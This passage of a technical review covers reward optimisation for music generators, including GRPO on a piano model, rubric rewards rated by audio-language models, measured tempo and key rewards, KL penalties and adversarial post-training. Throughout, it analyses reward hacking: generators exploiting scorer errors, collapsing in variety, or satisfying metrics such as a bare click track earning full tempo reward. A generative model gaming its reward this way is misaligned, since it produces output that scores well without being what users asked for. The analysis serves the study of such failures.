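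The most concrete example of a shortcut in these studies came from an earlier version of the entry. The team calculated TuneJury's scores from the full recordings, including any vocals, but trained the generator on copies with the vocals removed. The generator learned to add vocal-like artefacts to music that should have been instrumental. Its FAD was 0.515, compared with 0.337 for an otherwise identical run with scores calculated from the instrumental copies.

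The team attributes this to the generator inflating its reward, but this stage of training teaches the generator to imitate clips with a given score and doesn't directly push the score up. The full-recording scores partly reflected whether a track had vocals, and vocal removal probably left faint traces of singing in some clips, so the generator could have learned to associate those traces with high scores. Using instrumental scores reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and the team still ran every finished clip through vocal-removal software three times.

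### Whether exploitation shows that the reward is meaningful

Kim and colleagues argue that the rise in both reward and distance in their expert-iteration results is "independent evidence" that TuneJury captures a real preference signal, because neither random noise nor a score that simply tracked the other measures would produce it.

If a scorer gave a clip a new random number each time, the generator would have nothing to learn and its average score would not rise. But a meaningless score can still be consistent. If TuneJury's network were trained on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, it would become a fixed function of the CLAP and MERT features, unrelated to what people like. Some clips would score higher than others for arbitrary reasons, and fine-tuning on the top 90 would make the generator produce more clips like them. The score would rise, and the output would probably drift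 away from the reference music because the generator would be concentrating on an arbitrary subset of its range.

A meaningless score could therefore produce the same pattern. The pattern shows that TuneJury responds consistently to something the generator can change, as a loudness meter would. TuneJury's accuracy on held-out human choices is much better evidence that it reflects preference.

TuneJury is so quick to train that a control experiment would take little time. A researcher could repeat the learning-rate comparison with a scorer trained on shuffled labels, and again with 90 clips chosen at random. If the distance rose as much in those runs, most of the drift would come from fine-tuning on a few of the generator's own clips, whatever the score measured. If only the TuneJury run improved the CLAP score, that would be modest evidence for TuneJury. The TangoFlux result is harder to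 explain with a meaningless score, because the output moved closer to both real music and the prompts. The shared encoders weaken that argument too, though.

### Reinforcement learning on a piano model

Jonason and colleagues ran one of the few music experiments that compare mild and heavy reinforcement learning on the same generator, and tested the mild version with listeners. Their generator is a four-layer network trained on piano parts from a large collection of MIDI files. The reward is Audiobox's enjoyment score for the rendered audio.

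At each training step, the software creates eight prompts, each with a random tempo and time signature. The generator writes eight pieces for each prompt, and Audiobox scores the first ten seconds of all 64. If $r_i$ is the reward for piece $i$ and $r$ stands for all eight rewards for the same prompt, the signal that GRPO trains on, called the advantage, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

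Training makes pieces with a positive advantage more likely and pieces with a negative one less likely. Jonason and colleagues print the advantage formula with a plus sign instead of a minus between the reward and the mean, which must be a misprint. Suppose the eight rewards average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Pieces scoring 6.5 and 5.5 have advantages of 1 and −1 with the minus sign, but would have 25 and 23 with the plus sign, so training would strongly reinforce both.

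The main run lasted 200 steps, with a KL penalty weight of 0.04 and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. It took 50 minutes on one graphics card. Jonason and colleagues then generated 1,000 pieces with the original model and 1,000 with the tuned one. The tuned model's pieces had a higher average enjoyment score, and they also averaged higher on Audiobox's other three scores, which were not part of the reward.

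Some of the original model's pieces had very few notes, whereas the tuned model's usually had around 70. The tuned pieces had almost no empty beats and more often had several notes playing at once. They used more low notes, a wider range of pitches and possibly more notes from outside the scale. They were quieter on average but varied more in loudness within each piece. Repeating the training with prompts from real pieces gave similar results.

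Fourteen researchers from a university computer science department then rated short excerpts for enjoyment from 1 to 10. Each heard 15 excerpts from each model, unlabelled and in random order, though one listener did not finish. The original model's excerpts averaged 4.08, and the tuned model's scored 1.22 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.83. Jonason and colleagues excluded the four prompts for which the original model produced silence, which probably made the difference smaller. The effect varied between listeners with an estimated standard deviation of 0.87, which implies that roughly one listener in twelve would prefer the original model.

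This is good evidence that moderate optimisation against Audiobox can improve music for some listeners. It is less clear that the tuned model got better at composing. Much of the gain could have come from filling gaps and avoiding nearly empty pieces, and a simple filter for sparse output might have achieved part of it. The listeners were also a small group of colleagues, who could judge little about how a piece develops from ten-second excerpts.

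Jonason and colleagues next trained for 1,000 steps, once with the same KL penalty and once without it. The enjoyment scores rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. To show this, they averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces from each model on a grid of pitch and time. Varied pieces blur together when averaged this way, but the heavily trained models produced distinct patterns because many of their pieces had the same notes in the same places. The researchers didn't calculate a numerical measure of variety.

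Audiobox cannot penalise this loss of variety because it scores one clip at a time. Without a KL penalty, a generator would maximise its average reward by always producing the best-scoring piece, whatever the prompt. With a KL weight of 0.04, small differences in reward still have large effects. By the earlier formula for the ideal generator, an extra 0.1 points of reward multiplies a piece's relative probability by $e^{0.1/0.04} \approx 12$, and an extra half point by more than 250,000. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes these factors even larger when the deviation is below one. Much of the 200-step model's remaining variety is probably due to the short training run.

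Results in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* suggest that dividing by the standard deviation is not the main cause of the collapse. The paper's accompaniment model lost diversity under an older reinforcement-learning method and also under a version of GRPO that leaves out the division.

### Which results people have heard

| Experiment | Listening test |
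|---|---|
| TuneJury: best-of-N, latent optimisation and expert iteration | None |
| CMI-RM: best-of-N | 300 comparisons on 50 prompts |
| Piano model, 200 steps | 399 ratings from 14 people |
| Piano model, 1,000 steps | None |
| ICME 2026 entry trained with TuneJury | None |

Listeners have therefore judged only the milder forms of optimisation. In each experiment where a distance rose or variety collapsed, all the evidence of harm comes from automatic measures or plots of the notes. Nobody knows whether people would dislike individual clips or notice a problem only after hearing many of them.

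The competition shows that entries with similar automatic scores can get very different ratings from listeners. Hsieh and colleagues ranked the entries by FAD, CLAP score and the share of requested genres, instruments and moods that an audio-language model could detect. The entry trained with TuneJury came eighth, so it missed the listening test for the top six. Two finalists had almost the same CLAP scores (0.311 and 0.306) and detection rates (79.6% and 80.0%), and fairly similar FADs (0.557 and 0.514). The 35 listeners gave the first an average of 2.01 out of 5, by far the lowest of any finalist, and the second 3.34, the highest.

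## Using several judges, written criteria or direct measurements

A generator can get a higher score from one scorer by exploiting an error that other scorers don't share. A broader reward might prevent this, because the generator would have to exploit errors in several scorers at once or meet criteria covering everything from the melody to the ending. Developers can combine existing scorers or use an audio-language model to mark clips against written criteria. They can also measure a property such as tempo directly.

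### Written criteria against single scorers

*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, published in October 2026, compares single scorers with a rubric of seven criteria. Fit to the prompt counts for 25% of the reward. Style and instrumentation, structure and ending, and production quality count for 15% each, and melody, rhythm and overall musicality for 10% each. For each criterion, the rubric lists what to listen for and describes what a score of 0, 2, 5, 8 or 10 means. An audio-language model takes the clip, the prompt and the rubric as input and returns a score for each criterion. A developer can change this reward by editing the rubric, without collecting new ratings from listeners.

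The researchers tried three models as raters without training them further: Music Flamingo, which specialises in music, and two general models, Qwen2-Audio and the larger Qwen3-Omni. MusicGen-small made six clips for each of 4,416 prompts. Separate DPO runs used different rankings of these clips, pairing each of the top two clips for a prompt with each of the bottom two. The table gives the change in three automatic scores on test prompts.

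| Ranking used for training | CLAP score (0.23 before) | SongEval's scorer (about 2.2 before) | Audiobox (about 6.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | +0.013 | +0.051 | −0.187 |
| SongEval's scorer | +0.005 | +0.195 | −0.345 |
| Audiobox | −0.019 | −0.053 | +0.584 |
| Rubric, Music Flamingo | +0.006 | +0.010 | +0.035 |
| Rubric, Qwen2-Audio | +0.005 | +0.022 | +0.032 |
| Rubric, Qwen3-Omni | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.031 |

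Training with any single scorer raised that scorer's score and lowered at least one other. Training with the rubric raised all three scores with every rater, although that training used none of them. The researchers take this as a sign that rubrics resist narrow optimisation.

The rubric runs also changed the generator much less, which weakens that conclusion. The Audiobox run gained about 19 times as much on its own score as the Qwen3-Omni run did. If the Audiobox run's side effects grew in proportion to that gain, stopping it at a gain of 0.031 would have lowered the CLAP score by about 0.001 and the score from SongEval's scorer by about 0.003. The Qwen3-Omni run raised those two scores by about the same amounts. The rubric still improved both scores while Audiobox worsened them, but the experiment doesn't show that the rubric would still improve them under equally strong optimisation.

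The Audiobox figure is also an odd target because it averages all four Audiobox scores, including production complexity, which has little to do with what listeners prefer. That component may cause some of the conflict between Audiobox and the other two scorers. The study doesn't include a run that ranked clips by a combination of the three scorers, so it doesn't show whether the written criteria helped or whether any broad reward would have done as well.

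### Raters that rewarded the wrong thing

DPO barely affected the study's other generator, the diffusion model ACE-Step. None of the three scores moved by more than 0.015 in any run, so the researchers switched to DiffusionNFT, a form of reinforcement learning for diffusion and flow models. At each update, ACE-Step made four clips for each of eight prompts. Training moved it toward the clips that scored above the average for their prompt and away from those below. Because the clips come from the current generator, training can keep finding new ways to raise the rater's scores, which also makes it more likely to exploit the rater's errors.

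The researchers also varied how they asked for the ratings. A joint request asks for all seven scores at once, while separate requests start a new conversation for each criterion, so one score can't influence the next. These are the changes after 125 updates:

| Rater and type of request | CLAP score (0.22 before) | SongEval's scorer (1.96 before) | Audiobox (6.32 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music Flamingo, joint | −0.039 | −0.225 | −0.921 |
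| Music Flamingo, separate | +0.013 | +0.053 | +0.192 |
| Qwen2-Audio, joint | −0.058 | +1.198 | +0.885 |
| Qwen2-Audio, separate | −0.075 | +0.606 | +0.514 |
| Qwen3-Omni, joint | +0.008 | +0.020 | +0.418 |
| Qwen3-Omni, separate | +0.018 | +0.106 | +0.339 |

When a single request covered all seven criteria, Music Flamingo gave the same score on every criterion for more than 98% of clips. Training on those scores raised Music Flamingo's own ratings on every criterion but lowered all three outside scores. The researchers attribute this to the identical scores. These explain why the rubric added no detail, but a single accurate score could still have improved the music, so Music Flamingo must also have misjudged the clips overall. It had done no visible harm when it ranked clips for DPO on MusicGen-small, also with all criteria in one request. The generator and the rubric's wording differed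 too, but the contrast fits the pattern of a faulty scorer doing more damage under stronger optimisation.

Qwen2-Audio's failure would have been easier to miss. Both of its runs raised the SongEval and Audiobox scores more than the other four runs did, but lowered the CLAP score by between a quarter and a third. Neither SongEval's scorer nor Audiobox takes the prompt as input, so a developer who used only those two as held-out judges would have picked the joint Qwen2-Audio run as the best of the six. The researchers suspect that Qwen2-Audio favored generic polish over fit to the prompt.

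A weighted average allows such a trade. Suppose a clip loses three points on fit to the prompt and gains one point on each of the other six criteria. The loss lowers the reward by $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$ and the gains raise it by $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$, so the reward stays the same. A developer who considers fit to the prompt essential could instead reject any clip that scores below a set minimum on it.

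Separate requests fixed the problem with Music Flamingo but not with Qwen2-Audio, where the CLAP score fell further. With Qwen3-Omni, they improved the CLAP and SongEval scores more than a single request did, but improved the Audiobox score less. They also need seven calls per clip instead of one. Even with Music Flamingo, a longer run using separate requests had better results on all three outside scores at 50 and 100 updates than at 150 and 200, while the rater's own score kept rising.

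Qwen3-Omni was the only rater that improved all three scores both ways, and a small listening test also favored the version trained with separate requests. This is surprising because Qwen3-Omni predicts preferences poorly elsewhere. In *MuseCritic*, it scored songs on SongEval's five dimensions, and the average score matched only 53.75% of 733 votes from Music Arena, while dedicated music scorers matched between 67% and 71%. That test counted ties as errors, so it may understate how well Qwen3-Omni can rank clips. A weak rater can also be useful if its errors are mostly random, because they partly cancel out over the roughly 4,000 clips in a training run.

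### Measuring tempo, key and instruments

When a prompt asks for 120 beats per minute, software can check the tempo directly. The researchers trained ACE-Step on prompts that requested a tempo, a key or certain instruments, once with a measured reward and once with a rubric for that property, rated by Qwen3-Omni. For a requested tempo $b$ and a measured tempo $\hat b$, the measured reward was

$$r = e^{-0.058\,\max(0,\;|\hat b - b| - 5)},$$

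so any clip within five beats per minute of the request earned the full reward of 1. For key, a clip earned 1 if a key detector found exactly the requested key and 0 otherwise. For instruments, an automatic tagger compared the requested instruments with the strongest of the others on a list of five.

| Property | Before training | Best with measured reward | Best with rubric | Share of the measured gain that the rubric achieved |
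|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo score | about 0.27 | 0.555 | 0.353 | about a quarter |
| Correct key | about 4% | 12.6% | 4.8% | practically none |
| Instrument score | 0.414 | 0.592 | 0.443 | about a sixth |

The doubled tempo score shows that tempos got closer to the request, but it doesn't measure how many clips landed within five beats per minute of it. The researchers say the doubling means roughly twice as many did, but a clip 17 beats per minute off still earns 0.5, and a generator that missed every request by 15 would average about 0.555.

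The failure on key was predictable from a test of the raters that the researchers ran before training. On 150 clips with known properties, Qwen3-Omni's ratings didn't distinguish clips in the requested key from clips in other keys. The researchers' stated rule was to drop any rater that failed the test, but they trained on Qwen3-Omni's ratings anyway. Its rating for key rose during training while the share of clips in the correct key stayed at chance. In the same test, the researchers also checked whether a rater gave identical scores across criteria, and whether its instrument rating fell when they swapped the instruments named in the prompt. A developer can run these checks in an afternoon, before paying for training.

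Most of the runs peaked early. With the measured reward, the tempo score was highest after 40 updates and had fallen to 0.500 by update 60. The instrument score peaked after 20 updates with both rewards, and with the rubric reward it was below its starting value by update 30. Only the tempo run with the rubric reward had its best score at the last measurement.

These declines have different causes. In the measured runs, the same measurement served as both reward and test, so a falling test score means the generator got worse at earning its reward on new prompts. Unstable training or overfitting could cause that, but exploiting the scorer would have raised the score. In the rubric runs, the rater's score kept rising even when the measured property declined, as expected from over-optimisation.

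Using the same measure for training and testing also leaves exploitation undetected. A bare click track at the right speed would earn the full tempo reward. The researchers didn't report results from a second beat tracker or any measure of overall quality for these runs, so it's unknown whether the rest of the music got worse.

### Sung lyrics and written scores

A song generator may skip lines, repeat them or stop before the lyrics end. In *Towards Hallucination-Free Music*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the open song generator LeVo to follow its lyrics using the error rate in phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Their software isolates the singing, transcribes it with speech recognition, converts the words to phonemes and counts how many differ from those in the requested lyrics. Because it compares sounds, it doesn't penalise a song when the transcription contains a wrong Chinese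 character that sounds the same as the right one.

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues paired songs made from the same prompt according to their measured errors. For GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, they trained a separate model to predict the error rate. These two methods therefore optimised an imperfect estimate of the measurement. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because most songs had similar error rates.

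The automatic lyric score, one minus the error rate, rose from 0.77 to 0.84 with DPO and to between 0.82 and 0.83 with PPO and GRPO. Ten professional annotators then rated 20 songs from each version:

| Version | Lyric accuracy | Vocal melody | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.61 | 3.46 | 3.04 |
| DPO | 2.85 | 3.53 | 3.02 |
| Fine-tuning on accurate songs, then DPO | 3.16 | 3.56 | 3.04 |
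| PPO | 2.79 | 3.33 | 2.97 |
| GRPO | 2.18 | 3.43 | 2.97 |

Overall quality stayed about the same, and so did Audiobox's enjoyment and production quality scores. Improving the lyrics therefore seems to have done little harm to the music, at least on these 20 songs. But annotators rated the GRPO version's lyric accuracy well below the original's, even though its automatic score had improved. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result. The GRPO version may have learned to exploit the predictor or the speech recogniser, though the PPO version was trained with the same predictor and its rating rose. With so few songs, a handful of bad ones could also account for much of the drop. The researchers stopped the PPO and GRPO runs before the generator collapsed.

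A program can check music notation exactly because it can read every note. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* trains a general-purpose language model to write melodies in ABC notation, a plain-text format, using GRPO and no human ratings. Prompts combine constraints on key, metre, length, pitch range, final note, note lengths, melodic leaps and form. A melody earns 0.7 times the share of constraints it meets, plus 0.3 if it meets all of them. Meeting three out of four normally earns 0.525, and meeting all four earns 1.

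This reward lets GRPO learn from near misses. When the researchers rewarded only complete success, 55% of the groups of eight melodies in the first 50 updates had identical rewards, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. Partial credit reduced that share to 31%. On prompts with one to four constraints, the share of melodies meeting every constraint rose from 16% to about 80%.

Even exact rules have loopholes, and the researchers closed two in advance. Partial credit could reward a fragment that stays in the right key and range without forming a tune, so a malformed score gets no credit. When the researchers relaxed this rule, success on the whole benchmark fell from 58.0% to 53.4%. A melody's header can also name a key that the notes don't follow, so the program analyses the notes too and accepts only the requested key or its relative major or minor. It can't rely on the notes alone,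 because the analysis matched the key named in the header for only 75% of 400 traditional tunes.

The rule for form still has a loophole. A tune in AABA form must repeat its A section exactly, but the B section only has to differ from it, so changing a single note would satisfy the rule. No listeners took part in the study, and the researchers warn against reading a compliance score as a quality score.

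### Combining rewards on a common scale

Adding raw scores can give one scorer nearly all the influence. Suppose a generator's CLAP scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its production quality scores average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The production quality scores vary ten times as much, so they will largely determine which clips get the highest totals.

| Clip | CLAP score | Quality score | Raw total | CLAP, standardised | Quality, standardised | Standardised total |
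|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 6.5 | 6.90 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 0.25 | 6.9 | 7.15 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Clip B has the higher raw total, although it fits the prompt worse than average and is only slightly cleaner. Standardising subtracts each scorer's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that a typical difference on either scorer counts equally. Clip A then has a much higher total than clip B.

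*SCORE* (2025) applies this method to general audio, with the combined reward

$$\alpha\, z_{\text{CLAP}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{quality}},$$

where each $z$ is a standardised score and $\alpha$ sets the balance. In best-of-N selection, choosing by CLAP score alone raised the average CLAP score from 0.65 to 0.72 and the quality score from 5.73 to 5.81. Choosing by quality alone gave 0.67 and 6.32. Equal weights gave 0.71 and 6.21, most of both gains.

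The researchers also asked an audio-language model whether each clip contained what the prompt described, and recorded the probability of "yes". The average was 90.1% for unselected clips, 89.5% for clips selected on quality alone and 91.4% for those selected with the combined reward. They call the fall to 89.5% evidence of hacking, but it is about the size of the variation between their repeated runs. The combined reward did no better on this measure than the CLAP score alone (91.6%). Standardising the scores made little difference compared with averaging each clip's ranks in best-of-N selection. It helped more in a search that repeatedly scored half-finished clips, kept the best and added a little noise to copies of them.

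*SCORE* standardises scores using averages and standard deviations from a whole dataset, but selection and GRPO compare clips made for the same prompt. CLAP scores may differ greatly between prompts and very little between clips for one prompt. If CLAP scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 overall and 0.02 within a prompt, and quality scores had one of 0.5 in both cases, quality would still have 2.5 times as much influence as CLAP after standardising. A developer can avoid this by standardising with the typical spread within a prompt instead. A scorer that gives nearly every clip the same score is better left out, since standardising would only magnify its noise.

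### Requiring a clip to win on every reward

In a weighted sum, a very high score on one reward can outweigh a poor score on another. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) uses a stricter rule to choose preference pairs. Its rewards are the CLAP score, Audiobox's production quality score and a "semantic consistency" score. The last measures how confidently HuBERT, a speech model that the researchers retrained on music, assigns each moment of a clip to one of 1,024 learned categories of sound.

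The generator made 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. A pair of clips qualified only if one led the other on one reward by a margin larger than 95% of all the differences on that reward, and by at least the median difference on each of the other two. The required margins are based on each scorer's own results, so the rewards don't need a common scale.

Separate runs show what each reward contributed. The last two columns show how much the estimated tempo varied within a clip and how far the output was from a reference set of real music.

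| Rewards used | Production quality | CLAP score | Tempo variation (lower is steadier) | FAD (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.58 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| CLAP score | 7.80 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| CLAP score and production quality | 8.33 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three | 8.26 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

Training on the CLAP score alone made the rhythm less steady, and the consistency reward more than reversed this. However, the consistency reward could be exploited, because its highest scores often came from silence and noise. The researchers found this by examining high-scoring clips before training, and they excluded clips above a maximum score. A steadier tempo doesn't always make music better, and rewarding it could discourage expressive changes of speed.

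Requiring the winning clip to lead on all three rewards made training more effective. Without this rule, production quality reached only 7.99, but FAD stayed at 0.76, compared with 1.76 with the rule. Requiring all the scorers to agree selects winning clips that differ more from the losing ones, which may also push the generator further from real music.

Annotators still preferred the tuned 400-million-parameter generator to the original when they compared the two on 100 prompts. Its share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of losses, with a margin of error of 12 points. It also led by 24 points on fit to the prompt, even though its CLAP score fell from 0.29 to 0.28 on the benchmark that supplied the prompts. FAD on that benchmark rose from 2.70 to 6.47. A higher FAD, which indicates a larger distance from real music, is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't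 prove that listeners will like the output less.

### Rewards for a whole set of clips

The rewards described so far score one clip at a time, so they can't penalise a loss of variety. *DRAGON* (2025) can use rewards that score a set of clips as a whole. The generator makes two clips for each prompt in a batch, and these are split into two sets, with one clip per prompt in each. The algorithm takes the better-scoring set and goes through it clip by clip, swapping in the other clip for the same prompt whenever that improves the set's score. Training then moves the generator toward the clips in the final set and away from the others.

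This makes it possible to train directly on a distributional distance. The researchers compared a reward that splits each generated song into short chunks and measures that song's distance from the reference music with one that measures the distance for the whole set of generated songs. They tracked variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different clips would be as varied as the set. The score fell by an average of 17.7% with the per-song distance and 3.2% with the whole-set distance. The per-song reward encourages every clip to resemble all of the reference music, while the whole-set reward lets each clip match a different part of it.

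The Vendi score can also serve as a reward. Training on it alone raised it by 41% but distorted the music, because strange sounds also count as varied. When the researchers picked at random between the Vendi score and their aesthetic scorer at each step, both scores improved. This is another way to combine rewards without putting them on a common scale.

The distance between generated and real music depends heavily on the encoder used to measure it, so reducing it by one encoder's measure doesn't guarantee reducing it by another's. In one run, the researchers tuned a generator to reduce the whole-set distance, measured with the generator's own audio encoder. They then drew 1,000 samples of 40 clips from the output. By that encoder's measure, the tuned generator was closer to the reference music than the original generator was in 70.5% of samples. Measured with CLAP against the same music,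 it was closer in only 1.0%. These percentages show how consistent the change was, but not how large.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose $n$ scorers each have random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

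Averaging four scorers cuts the error variance by three quarters if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it cuts the variance by only 15%, and no number of scorers could cut it by more than 20%. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a generator that can't gain from errors unique to one scorer can still gain from errors they all share.

The clearest risk comes from scorers that share an encoder. *DRAGON*'s aesthetic scorer, for example, is a small model on top of CLAP. A generator tuned on the CLAP score beat the original on predicted aesthetics for 68.7% of prompts. Some of that improvement may be real, but the two scores were not independent. The aesthetic scores also differed from listeners' judgments. The generator trained on the aesthetic scorer won 85.2% of comparisons on that score, and one trained on a per-song distance won 78.3%. In a test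 with 21 listeners, the two generators beat the original 60.2% and 61.0% of the time, respectively.

Shared training data can cause the same problem even when the models differ. The scorer in *MuseCritic* was trained on SongEval's ratings, and the generator trained with it improved on nine automatic scores. Five of those come from SongEval's scorer, which was trained on ratings from the same listeners and may have the same biases, such as the one toward pop. The other four, from Audiobox, are better evidence because that scorer was trained on other people's ratings.

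Several scores from one model are even less independent. An audio-language model that scores a clip on seven criteria is still one judge, because the same model processes the clip each time. *MR-FlowDPO* used Audiobox's production quality score as a reward and then reported Audiobox's enjoyment score as a sign of better musicality, though both scores come from the same model. The paper's listening test is much stronger evidence.

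Before training, a developer can estimate how much scorers' errors overlap by collecting listeners' ratings of a few hundred clips from the untrained generator. For each scorer, the developer fits its scores to the ratings, subtracts the fitted values and checks whether the residuals correlate between scorers. Low correlations are encouraging, but they are measured on ordinary clips, and optimisation may lead to unusual ones that the scorers misjudge in the same way.

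Each scorer added to the reward also leaves one fewer for checking the result. Because the rubric study kept the CLAP score out of training, its researchers could use it to show that Qwen2-Audio neglected the prompt. If CLAP, SongEval's scorer and Audiobox had all been in the reward, the researchers would have needed another judge of prompt fit, or listeners, to test whether a rise in all three scores reflected a real improvement.

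## Keeping the generator close to real music

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and restrain the generator, so that its output stays close to real music even where the scorer is wrong. The usual restraints are a KL penalty, a bonus for randomness and rules against known faults. A newer approach is to train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell generated music from real music.

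### Sequence Tutor

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) made early use of the KL penalty in music in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 MIDI files, but its melodies were dull, and 63.3% of the notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. They then tuned the network by reinforcement learning, using hand-written rules from music theory as the reward. The rules rewarded staying in key, resolving leaps and repeating short motifs, and subtracted 100 points whenever a note repeated too often.

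To keep what the network had learned from real melodies, they froze a copy of the network as the reference model and added a KL penalty. Their objective is equivalent to the standard one with $\beta = 0.5$, a value they chose because they liked how the results sounded.

Jaques and colleagues tried three versions of the method. All three cut excessive repetition to 0.03% of notes or less, and people in an online study with 192 ratings preferred each of them to the original network. Another version, trained on the rules without any penalty, drifted so far that the reference model gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, about the same as for random choices among the 38 options. The penalty clearly preserved some of the original training. However, the listening study didn't include the version without a penalty, so the penalty's effect on enjoyment is unknown.

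Of the three tuned versions, the one whose notes were most probable under the reference model played 28.7% of its notes out of key, compared with at most 1% for the other two and 0.1% for the original network. Listeners also liked it less than the other two tuned versions.

### What the KL penalty cannot do

The penalty has two parts, which are easier to see when written out:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)] + H(p_\theta).$$

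The first part favors clips with high probability under the reference model. The second, the entropy $H$, favors spreading probability over many different clips. Neither measures musical quality. If a dull clip and a lovely one are equally likely under the reference model, only the reward distinguishes them, so the penalty cannot correct a mistaken reward.

The penalty can also preserve the reference model's faults. The *Sequence Tutor* version that played many notes out of key still produced strings of repeated notes, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the reference model's strong tendency to repeat notes.

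The KL penalty also does little to prevent loss of variety. Suppose a generator drops everything except the safest 1% of the reference model's output and keeps the relative probabilities within that 1%. The KL divergence is only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. With the weight of 0.04 that Jonason and colleagues used for their piano model, the penalty is 0.18 points, so a slightly larger gain on Audiobox's ten-point scale would outweigh it.

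A KL penalty can also fail when the scorer makes rare, extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a generator can get an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being any more useful than the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces a certain glitch once in a million clips, and the scorer overrates it by 1,000 points. A generator that produces the glitch in 1% of clips raises its average reward by about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.08.

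The text reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works better. It is unknown whether music scorers do too. The CLAP score can't have heavy-tailed errors because it never exceeds 1, but TuneJury's score has no fixed limit.

A stronger penalty would prevent more of these failures, but it also limits how much the generator can improve. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection about image generators in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. *iADD* (2026), another image study, found that a KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking but gave worse results than the study's own method without the penalty. Both papers propose alternatives to the penalty, so there was some incentive to find fault with it.

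### A chord player that cannot hear ahead

The fullest test of these restraints in music comes from live accompaniment, where a person plays a melody and a model adds chords. The model has to choose each chord before it receives the note the chord will accompany. A model trained only to imitate existing songs does this badly. After a few wrong chords, it tends to continue its own progression regardless of the melody.

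*Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* used reinforcement learning to train an accompaniment model to recover from its mistakes. Its reward models learned to distinguish a melody's real chords from chords taken from another song, so they needed no human ratings. The KL penalty kept the accompaniment model close to a teacher model that was given the whole melody in advance. Using the usual reference, the model before tuning, would have kept it from responding to the player. Training also penalised chords held too long, silences and early endings.

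The note-in-chord ratio measures harmony as the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord. If a melody spends equal time on C, D, E and F over a C major chord (C, E and G), the ratio is 50%. Tuning raised the ratio from 37.0% to 48.2%, compared with 70.9% for the real songs. Real melodies often pass through notes outside the chord, so the goal isn't 100%.

Meanwhile, the rhythm became less varied. The entropy of the chord lengths fell from 2.21 to 1.35, compared with 2.19 in real songs, because the model mostly held its chords for two or four beats. The researchers suggest that it was choosing "safer" progressions. Ten musicians still preferred the tuned model to the imitation-trained one, but they judged eight-second clips, which are too short to reveal repetition over several minutes.

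A later study, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, treats this narrowing as reward hacking. Its authors include Yusong Wu, who led the ReaLchords work, and Natasha Jaques of *Sequence Tutor*. They retrained ReaLchords with rules that penalised silence in more than 4% of frames while the melody was playing, and more than four repeats of a chord in a row. One musician who played with it complained that it kept giving "the same two chords", which the repetition rule allows if the model alternates between them.

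### Training a discriminator alongside the generator

The study's remedy, generative adversarial post-training (GAPT), adds a discriminator to the reward. The discriminator sees a sequence of chords without the melody and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from a real song. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator plays chords along with a batch of melodies from the dataset.
2. Each result gets a reward that adds up, with equal weight, its harmonic and rhythmic fit to the melody, any rule penalties, and the discriminator's reward of $-\log(1-D)$.
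3. Reinforcement learning with PPO updates the generator.
4. On some steps, the discriminator also trains, with real chords labelled as real and the generator's latest chords labelled as generated.

The discriminator's reward is 0.11 when $D = 0.1$, 0.69 when $D = 0.5$ and 2.30 when $D = 0.9$. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, an ideal discriminator would output $D = p_{\mathrm{data}}/(p_{\mathrm{data}}+p_\theta)$, where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the sequence's probability among real songs. The reward then becomes

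$$-\log(1-D) = \log\left(1 + \frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}}{p_\theta}\right).$$

The reward is lower for progressions the generator overuses and higher for those it underuses, relative to real songs. A progression earns 0.11 if the generator plays it nine times as often as real songs do, and 1.10 if it plays it half as often as they do. Scorers that rate one clip at a time can't adjust the reward this way.

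If the discriminator learns too fast, $D$ falls close to zero for everything the generator plays, so better and worse outputs get almost the same reward. To prevent this, the researchers trained the discriminator only once for every five generator updates during a 200-step warm-up. After that, they trained it only when the average reward it gave over the latest three generator updates exceeded 1.0. For a single sequence, a reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D = 0.63$, so the generator had to become fairly convincing before the discriminator was trained again. In the main run of 1,000 steps, the discriminator was trained 40 times during the warm-up and only 27 times afterwards.

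### Effects on harmony and variety

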